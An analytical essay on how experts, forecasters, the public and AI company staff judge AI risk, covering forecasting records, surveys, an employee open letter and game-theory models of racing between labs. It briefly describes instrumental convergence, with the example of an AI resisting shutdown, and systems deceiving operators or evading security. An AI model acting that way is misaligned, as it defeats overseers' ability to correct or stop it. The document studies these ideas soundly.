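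Since June 2025, the institute has been running a longer test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025). Every month, more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer questions with probabilities and written explanations. The experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, and fewer than half of them are AI researchers as the large surveys define the term. The institute plans to continue for three years and check whose predictions come true.

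Most of the panel's questions are still open. The early results suggest that the experts again expected progress to be too slow. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The experts had in effect expected a model to solve two of them, and it solved five.)

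The panel's survey in April and May 2026 asked about METR's estimate of the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

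Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with actual results. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The larger errors again came from underestimating progress.

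The superforecasters no longer seem more sceptical about AI than the experts. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their estimate of how much AI will affect society by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts' did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute reports that, if this happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel would also judge its own forecasts, because the question resolves when most of its members agree.

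This record supports using researchers' forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, with some allowance for progress being faster than they expect. It gives much less support to their estimates of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on 38 short-term questions, most of them not about AI, had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so a government can't use those scores to decide whose risk estimates to trust.

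*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, also finds that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to check calibration, meaning whether events that forecasters call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. It adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a median alone.

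Sarma and colleagues still think that such forecasts are useful. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. They could decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. This answers much of the objection about forecasting skill, at least for inexpensive preparations. A long pause in AI development would cost far more, so the case for one depends partly on whether the danger is 10% or 0.1%.

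### Researchers who do not know the safety arguments

A researcher's estimate of AI's danger is weaker evidence if they have never heard the main arguments for concern. One of these arguments involves a tendency that Bengio and colleagues describe, known as instrumental convergence. A few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so very different systems may pursue them. For example, a system that manages a shipping company's routes can't do so after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that goal.

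*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts know such ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). About 66% of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had come through the fellowship programme that supported the study.

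Only 21% of the respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term. The survey's detailed results show a higher share.) The alignment problem was better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

People who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more worried. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with one explaining about 5% of the variation in the other. Some comparisons look stronger. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our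 AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its vocabulary. Expecting AGI soon may also lead people both to worry more and to read more. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could produce much of the correlation on their own, since they know the terms from their work and were far less inclined than the others to think the risks overstated.

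The survey did include an experiment, which is a better way to test for causation. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Participants were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the different texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that explaining the argument to researchers is enough to persuade them. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can teach only a little about AI safety.

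The familiarity questions may also understate what researchers understand, because they were about technical terms. Most respondents did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with a similar idea, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people overstate those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

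The survey mainly weakens the case for treating AI researchers as a single body of experts on catastrophe. Many have not studied the subject. Those who have are self-selected, and in Field's sample they knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. Policymakers would do better to ask both groups for their reasons than to average their probabilities, particularly where a machine learning specialist can say which step in a safety argument conflicts with how current systems behave.

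### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a related difficulty in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he proposes a curve to describe how trust in a technology varies with closeness to it. He calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

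The curve shows how uncertain people are about a technology at different distances from it. Those who build it are fairly uncertain, because they know how many judgements and awkward test results lie behind each official figure. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but do not build it, such as programme managers and users. They receive the figures without the doubts. It is highest among outsiders who distrust the institutions responsible or favour some other technology. (Despite its name, the trough is the place where people are most certain.)

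Applied to AI, the curve predicts that researchers who train and test models will have more doubts than the executives they report to, and that outside critics will have the most. If so, a government briefed by chief executives would hear less doubt than the companies' researchers have. That would be a reason for it to speak to the researchers directly, even if it did not want to adopt their opinions.

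O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the related idea that "distance lends enchantment", since the researchers closest to the technology were more uncertain. But they did not survey managers, who are supposed to be the most certain, so their results can't show whether the trough exists. Members of the public in their comparison were also much less enchanted than the researchers, which fits the doubtful outsiders on MacKenzie's curve better than that idea.

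The LEAP panel offers mixed evidence. According to Murphy and colleagues, the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, which is roughly what we would expect from the curve if those leaders are in the trough. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar forecasts. In the first three rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference (7.8%, against about 5% expected by chance). If closeness to AI strongly affected people's expectations, the economists' forecasts should have differed clearly from the others.

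MacKenzie's idea also needs some care when applied to AI rather than missiles. A missile officer was certain that the weapon would hit its target. An AI executive may be certain that the technology will be enormously powerful but quite unsure whether it will be safe, so his place on the curve depends on the question. The term "researcher" is also ambiguous. A biologist who uses a language model to sort papers may count as an AI researcher in a survey, but she is a user of that model and has no special access to the doubts of the people who trained it. Builders can also fool themselves about a system because they have put years into it. The most useful judgments probably come from people who have tested the particular system and do not depend on its success.

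### How much risk to accept

Even if researchers agreed on everything about AI, including the exact chance of a catastrophe, governments would still have to decide whether that chance was worth taking. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecasts may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently. An official who tolerates more risk than a researcher would is therefore not necessarily mistaken about AI.

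Experts and the public have very different attitudes toward AI. McClain and colleagues surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They recruited the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered business, policy or ethics. The expert results describe only those who answered, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well enough to adjust for those who didn't.

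| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

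LEAP found a smaller gap in 2026, when 57.5% of its experts and 42% of its public group expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The two studies recruited participants differently, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the public has become more positive about AI.

These results complicate the case for simply moving governments towards researchers' views. Researchers take seriously a risk of extinction that some politicians have barely discussed, but they are also much more optimistic than voters about AI in general. Advocates who quote researchers on extinction rarely ask governments to share this optimism. A politician who adopted all the views of Pew's experts might become more worried about catastrophe and less worried about jobs and loneliness.

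Part of the gap concerns facts. For example, 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, and people who know about self-driving vehicles may well be better judges of that. But the experts can also be right to expect AI to benefit them, and the public right to expect less for itself, because someone who builds AI for a living is more likely to gain from it than someone whose job it might replace.

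Experts' views also differ by gender. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% rather than 56%, so the experts' overall view depends partly on who became an expert. The gap need not come from values alone, since men and women may do different kinds of AI work.

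The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world but reject the most drastic measures. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also calls "normal" even though they transformed societies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, as people find uses for it and change how they work, which would give companies, courts and regulators time to adjust. They therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

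Their institute's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one failure can defeat it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The paper also concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warns that they may have to take extraordinary measures later if they don't invest now.

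The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the timetable. It forecasts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with systems far beyond anything the normal-technology argument allows for. If this is right, institutions will not have decades to adapt. Most of this disagreement is factual, and evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development could change minds on both sides.

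Until that evidence is available, a government has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. It could impose heavy restrictions on a technology that turns out to be normal, and lose years of medical and economic benefits. Or it could rely on resilience and then face a disaster too severe to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and do not put probabilities on the alternatives. That is reasonable for a forecast, but a policy on catastrophes has to consider outcomes much worse than the median. Their opponents have a different problem, because a small chance of disaster could justify almost any restriction if nobody considers the harm it would do.

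Consider a proposal to delay the training of a more powerful model by a year. Researchers and independent evaluators can say what existing models do. With forecasters, they can estimate what the next one might do. AI safety specialists can explain how people might lose control of it, though they will disagree about how likely that is. Economists and diplomats know more than any of them about what a delay would cost and whether rival countries would respect it. None of these people has special authority over how large a risk of catastrophe is worth taking for an earlier cure for a disease. The people who would bear the risk have the best claim to decide that, usually through their representatives. (A national vote can't speak for people in other countries, who would bear some of it too.)

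Experts and the public held similar views on regulation, at least in the United States. McClain and colleagues found that about six in ten adults and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats agreed. Yet 62% of the adults and 53% of the experts had little confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

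## What company leaders and employees believe

The people who run AI companies mostly say they believe in the risk, which suggests that if their companies do less about it than researchers want, disbelief is probably not the reason. The leaders of the best-known frontier developers expect powerful AI sooner than most researchers do, and some have put the risk of catastrophe above the researchers' median estimate. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the clearest exception. But industry leaders also sound more hopeful than academics about AI in general, and one former employee says that executives are more frightened in private than they admit.

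### Timelines and risk estimates

Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, or roughly the early 2030s. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei said that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026, or could take much longer. Hassabis told reporters in March 2025 that he expected human-level AI in five to ten years. By contrast, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

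Definitions explain little of this difference, because the panel's definition of AGI and the standard of outdoing a Nobel Prize winner are both demanding. The type of statement explains more. "As early as 2026" is the early end of a range, while the panel's 2050 is the middle of one. Someone whose middle estimate was 2040 could truthfully say that such AI might arrive in 2028. But Hassabis's five to ten years sounds more like a central estimate, and even the end of that period comes 15 years before the panel's date.

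Estimates of the danger are harder to compare, because people have different outcomes in mind.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 (median) | 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2025 | 20% | Annihilation | None |
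| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade |

About a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents gave 25% or more, so Amodei's figure would put him among the most worried quarter of published researchers. Musk's figure is close to the respondents' mean of 18%. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, is a good deal more alarmed than the median researcher, because he gives the same figure but allows only ten years and counts only an outcome in which everybody dies.

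None of these three answered AI Impacts' question, so their numbers can't strictly show whether they are more or less worried than the researchers it surveyed. But the numbers make it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders, for example, have never taken the danger seriously.

A leader can also think the risk is high and still be optimistic. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in the summer of 2025 that the underlying risk was quite high, but that he was optimistic because humanity would rise to meet it. Hassabis, who works under him, told Fridman the same summer that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but declined to give a number. Both men might be counted as optimists in a survey of overall attitudes to AI, and their views on extinction might not be recorded.

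### How industry leaders argue in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analysed Lex Fridman's podcast interviews. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used 463 transcripts. In a September 2026 revision, they identified 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. They assigned each conclusion to up to three topics, such as extinction or jobs, and labelled its attitude on each. Of the 3,215 labels, 1,375 were pessimistic, 1,184 optimistic and 656 neutral.

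Truong and colleagues did most of this with AI. Two language models independently broke each speaker's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. The researchers then compared the conclusions of people in different professions.

Industry leaders sounded more positive than academics. After adjusting for topic, their odds of reaching an optimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one were about 60% higher, and their odds of reaching a pessimistic one were about 43% lower. Industry technical staff were not clearly more optimistic than academics, but their odds of a pessimistic conclusion were about 55% lower. These percentages are converted from the paper's regression coefficients. Under MacKenzie's certainty trough, technical staff should voice more doubt than their leaders. The results fit this only partly, because technical staff were less often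 optimistic than leaders but no more pessimistic.

This is the best evidence that leaders are less alarmed than researchers, but it is fairly weak. The comparison pools every topic from extinction to the meaning of life, so it doesn't show that leaders are calmer about extinction. Fridman chose the guests, and "industry" covers far more than frontier developers. The result also depends on the version of the paper. In the December 2025 version, Truong and colleagues found executives no more optimistic than academics, and the difference in pessimism fell just short of statistical significance. Their method assumes that speakers try to be coherent but not that they are sincere, so an executive who hid his terror would count as calm.

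The study is more informative about why people disagree. For each pair of opposing arguments, it used models to identify "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On existential risk, the revised study found 7,526 conflicting pairs. On average, about 40% of the roots in a pair were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. The optimists want to avoid extinction as much as the pessimists do, but the two groups disagree about whether AI will develop in ways that nobody can predict or correct.

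This gives some reason to hope that evidence could close the gap, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a moral principle. But the disagreement is partly about future events, so some of the evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

### The leaders and scientists who disagree

In a 2024 interview with Fridman, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave one of the most developed arguments against alarm about AI. As Truong and colleagues reconstruct it, he expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can build a system as smart as a cat, add safeguards, and continue from there. He compares this to jet engines, which became safe through decades of refinement rather than a general theory of safety. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence itself, and that developers have every incentive to make AI submissive. If some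 systems go rogue anyway, he thinks better ones can be used against them.

The study contrasts this view with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanently controlling superintelligence is about as possible as building a perpetual motion machine. He replies that people made other technologies safe by learning from failures they survived, which they couldn't do if a single failure could kill everyone. In his view, software that can rewrite itself would have to stay free of serious faults for a century or more. The two men disagree about whether progress will be gradual, whether good AI can contain bad AI, and whether the history of other technologies applies.

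People who quote LeCun's confidence in safeguards tend to leave out that he is talking about a different kind of AI, designed around explicit objectives such as obeying humans. He says the large language models behind today's chatbots can't be controlled this way. He is still relaxed about them because he doesn't believe they will lead to human-level intelligence. But if he is wrong about that, his argument offers little reassurance, because the powerful systems would lack those safeguards.

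The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that warnings of extinction aren't science because they make no testable predictions. He also thinks it is contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to destroy the world but dim enough to follow a badly written rule to the letter. The demand for testable claims is fair, and an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, partly meets it. Yudkowsky says the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past security measures, and evaluators can test for those abilities. Andreessen's second objection is weaker, because a clever system might understand what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

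Zuckerberg has more power than LeCun but a less developed theory. In 2017, he called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". In 2025, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "in sight" and would raise new safety concerns. His main worry, however, is that a few institutions will control the technology, and he would rather make it available to everyone. Many researchers share that worry, but those who fear loss of control would object that spreading a system nobody can control doesn't make it safer.

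### How views differ between frontier companies and universities

The podcast contains what people are willing to say to a large audience. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field and two colleagues spoke to researchers privately in August and September 2025 and promised them anonymity. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did.

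The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The team found seven of the 25 through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. These researchers had therefore thought about automated AI research and were willing to discuss it, which makes it less surprising that 20 of the 25 named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

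Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of telling a brilliant research idea from a mediocre one. The company researchers described regular conversations about the subject at work. One said their company's leaders were "aware of these worries", raised them unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. But a PhD student said that bringing up an intelligence explosion in universities could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

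Company researchers took the scenario more seriously than academics did, contrary to the usual complaint that researchers warn and companies don't listen. One company researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less well informed than some politicians.

The interviewees offered several explanations. One former frontier researcher said that insiders had seen each argument for an imminent slowdown proved wrong. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI and to a culture that rewards criticism. Some company researchers admitted that frontier developers tend to attract people who are already believers. More sceptical participants noted that these companies depend on investors, who welcome claims that the companies' products will soon be extraordinary.

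A sample of this size can show what the reasons are, but not how common they are. Field alone developed the themes from the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same ones. For the charts comparing the groups, the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each person's position, which is slightly awkward in a study of what AI companies believe, though probably harmless.

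The University College London survey found no such split on existential risk between universities and industry, but most of its industry respondents did not work for frontier developers. A few companies seem to differ from everyone else more than industry differs from academia.

### What staff said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. They also write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. They worry that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

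In a letter, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to the letter, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing down together. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder compares the request to wanting brakes that could be used if necessary, and adds that the signatories disagree among themselves.

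*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, of which 867 are named and 267 are anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. Fortune (2026) also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Zhao's signature is notable because no leader from Meta had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023.

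OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. Employees of the two companies who signed were therefore taking a position their employer shared, which required less courage than it might have otherwise.

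The petition shows that more than a thousand employees, some of them very senior, wanted the means to slow down. Unlike a poll, it has no record of employees who saw it and declined to sign, or who never heard of it, so we can't tell from it what a typical employee thinks.

Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his posts and some of the replies.

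Hubinger's estimate comes from one of those replies. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to find one. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called this a common view among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely extinction was, but he found the pace "frankly terrifying".

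Zeteo selected alarming posts from the replies to an extremely popular alarming post, so the collection doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed or ignored it. Several insiders confirmed Coxon's claim that researchers are afraid, but none of the replies quoted here confirms his claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private. The evidence for that is mainly Coxon's own word. He was in a position to know, but he had just left in anger, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

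### The suspicion that fear is a sales pitch

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about danger because it helps them. Investors and customers may conclude that a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful. Fear may also lead to regulation that a large company can afford but its smaller rivals can't.

Some of the evidence fits. Companies that have to raise money do have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Anthropic's warnings also sometimes match its commercial interests closely. Willison reports that in July, days before the employee letter, Amodei warned of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. A company that sells access to an expensive model would want that crackdown even if the model were perfectly safe. (Anthropic also said that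 it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.)

Altman, Amodei and Christiano wrote about the dangers of AI before OpenAI or Anthropic had a chatbot to sell, so they did not invent the danger as marketing. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, recalls that Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. A cynic could answer that the fear was useful from the start, because OpenAI attracted its first staff and donors partly by promising to handle the danger well, but the fear could be both useful and sincere.

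Coxon reports that the warnings are stronger in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if they were mainly advertising. Field's interviewees, who had no audience and whose names the study withheld, described the same worries as a normal subject of conversation at work. Some of the public statements would also make poor advertisements. Saying that a product may be immensely powerful might attract an investor, but Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for controlling it probably wouldn't.

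Personal sacrifices are better evidence of belief than statements. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic while the company was planning to go public. Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing" (an overly clever sales trick). He has not had to act on that offer, and Zeteo reasonably asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way once the shares were worth billions.

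The evidence suggests that staff are sincere about AI risk, and that leaders such as Amodei, whose concern is older than his company, probably are too. Their sincerity doesn't show that they are right, since people who fear AI are more likely to join a company that talks about the danger, and they then work with colleagues who share that fear. It also doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company can profit from warnings that its leaders and staff believe.

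## Why companies that accept the risk keep racing

A company can fear the technology it is building and still build it as fast as it can, because its safety also depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warned that competition might cause AI companies to "under-invest in safety". The paper it announced, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell and colleagues, 2019), explains that customers, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reasons to make their products safe. These reasons appear to be weaker for AI companies, and competition can weaken them further by rewarding speed.

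In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) quote Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, who says that people do not tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. An airline that skipped maintenance to save time would probably lose its passengers, so it has less to gain from racing than an AI company does.

### How a race wears down safety

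*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Choosing less safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

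The model also includes how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more.

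With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But if the two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), both choose full safety and the chance of a disaster falls to zero.

In the model, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own skill, or both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a strong team that knows a rival is close behind. This complicates the case for companies being more open about their progress, though the model concerns openness about capabilities, not about safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

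### A game with two companies

A simpler game shows the same conflict. Two companies each decide whether to race or to pace. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A company that leads alone gains 10, two equal companies gain 5 each, and a company that falls behind gains nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 10% if only one does and 2% if neither does. If a catastrophe happens, each company loses C, whoever caused it.

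| The company | Its rival | The company's payoff | With C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 5 − 0.20C | 1 |
| Races | Paces | 10 − 0.10C | 8 |
| Paces | Races | 0 − 0.10C | −2 |
| Paces | Paces | 5 − 0.02C | 4.6 |

With C = 20, each company gets 4.6 if both pace and 1 if both race. But each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival paces, a company gets 8 by racing and 4.6 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and −2 by pacing. Both companies therefore race, even though both would be better off if they both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term for the real companies' position in July 2026.

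The result changes if the loss from a catastrophe, C, is large enough. When its rival is racing, a company that also races gains 5 and adds ten percentage points to the risk, so racing is worthwhile if 0.1C is less than 5, or C is below 50. When its rival is pacing, the company still gains 5 by racing but adds only eight points to the risk, from 2% to 10%, so racing is worthwhile if C is below 62.5. A company therefore races whatever its rival does if C is below 50, and paces whatever its rival does if C is above 62.5.

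When C is between 50 and 62.5, each company prefers to do the opposite of what its rival does. At C = 55, if the rival races, a company loses 6 by racing and 5.5 by pacing. If the rival paces, the company gets 4.5 by racing and 3.9 by pacing. Each company therefore benefits from looking reckless, because a rival convinced that it will race no matter what does better to pace and let it take the lead.

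In this game, beliefs about harm change what companies do only if they cross a threshold. Persuading both companies that they would lose 40 rather than 20 in a catastrophe would double their estimate of the damage without changing their choices. The commercial reward matters just as much, so a boom in AI revenue could cancel out the effect of a better understanding of the risk. If all the gains double, the thresholds double too, to 100 and 125, and a company with C = 70 that used to pace will now race.

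C also includes only what the company itself stands to lose. The two companies' gains add up to 10 whatever they do, so racing produces nothing extra for them as a pair and only adds danger. People with no stake in either company would want both to pace at any C above zero. (The game leaves out the value of speed itself, which matters to someone waiting for a cure.)

Racing towards human extinction is harder to explain with this game. Extinction would kill the executives too, so those who take the risk seriously should put C well above the threshold of 62.5, which is only about six times the value of leading alone. Perhaps they doubt that their own restraint would make any difference. Suppose a company thinks that a racing rival will bring a 10% chance of catastrophe whether or not it joins in. Racing then gains it 5 and adds no risk, so it races however large C is. *Strategic Preemption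 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model, where players race regardless of the size of the shared disaster. A company can more easily believe that its own restraint would change nothing when there are more frontier developers.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that payoffs like these create a prisoner's dilemma but denies that they match the real ones. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival always responds to racing by racing, neither company can get the 8 that tempts them both, and the choice is between 4.6 and 1.

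### A company that trusts itself more than its rivals

Anthropic gives another reason for building a technology it fears. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it calls its strategy "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful ones.

That belief changes the company's payoffs. Suppose it thinks a careless rival racing alone would bring a 25% chance of catastrophe, and that its joining the race would reduce this to 20%, perhaps because others would copy its precautions. If the rival races, joining in now gains the company 5 and also lowers the risk, so it will race however high C is. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to race, so a better briefing on the dangers might make it go faster.

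The same company may still prefer to pace if its rival does. With C = 100, it gets 3 if both pace, 0 if it races alone, −15 if both race and −25 if it paces while the rival races, so it does best by matching its rival. If both companies see the payoffs this way, either mutual pacing or mutual racing would last, because neither company would gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player mainly needs to be sure of what the other will do. Penalties would matter less than a reliable way to check that the other company has slowed down.

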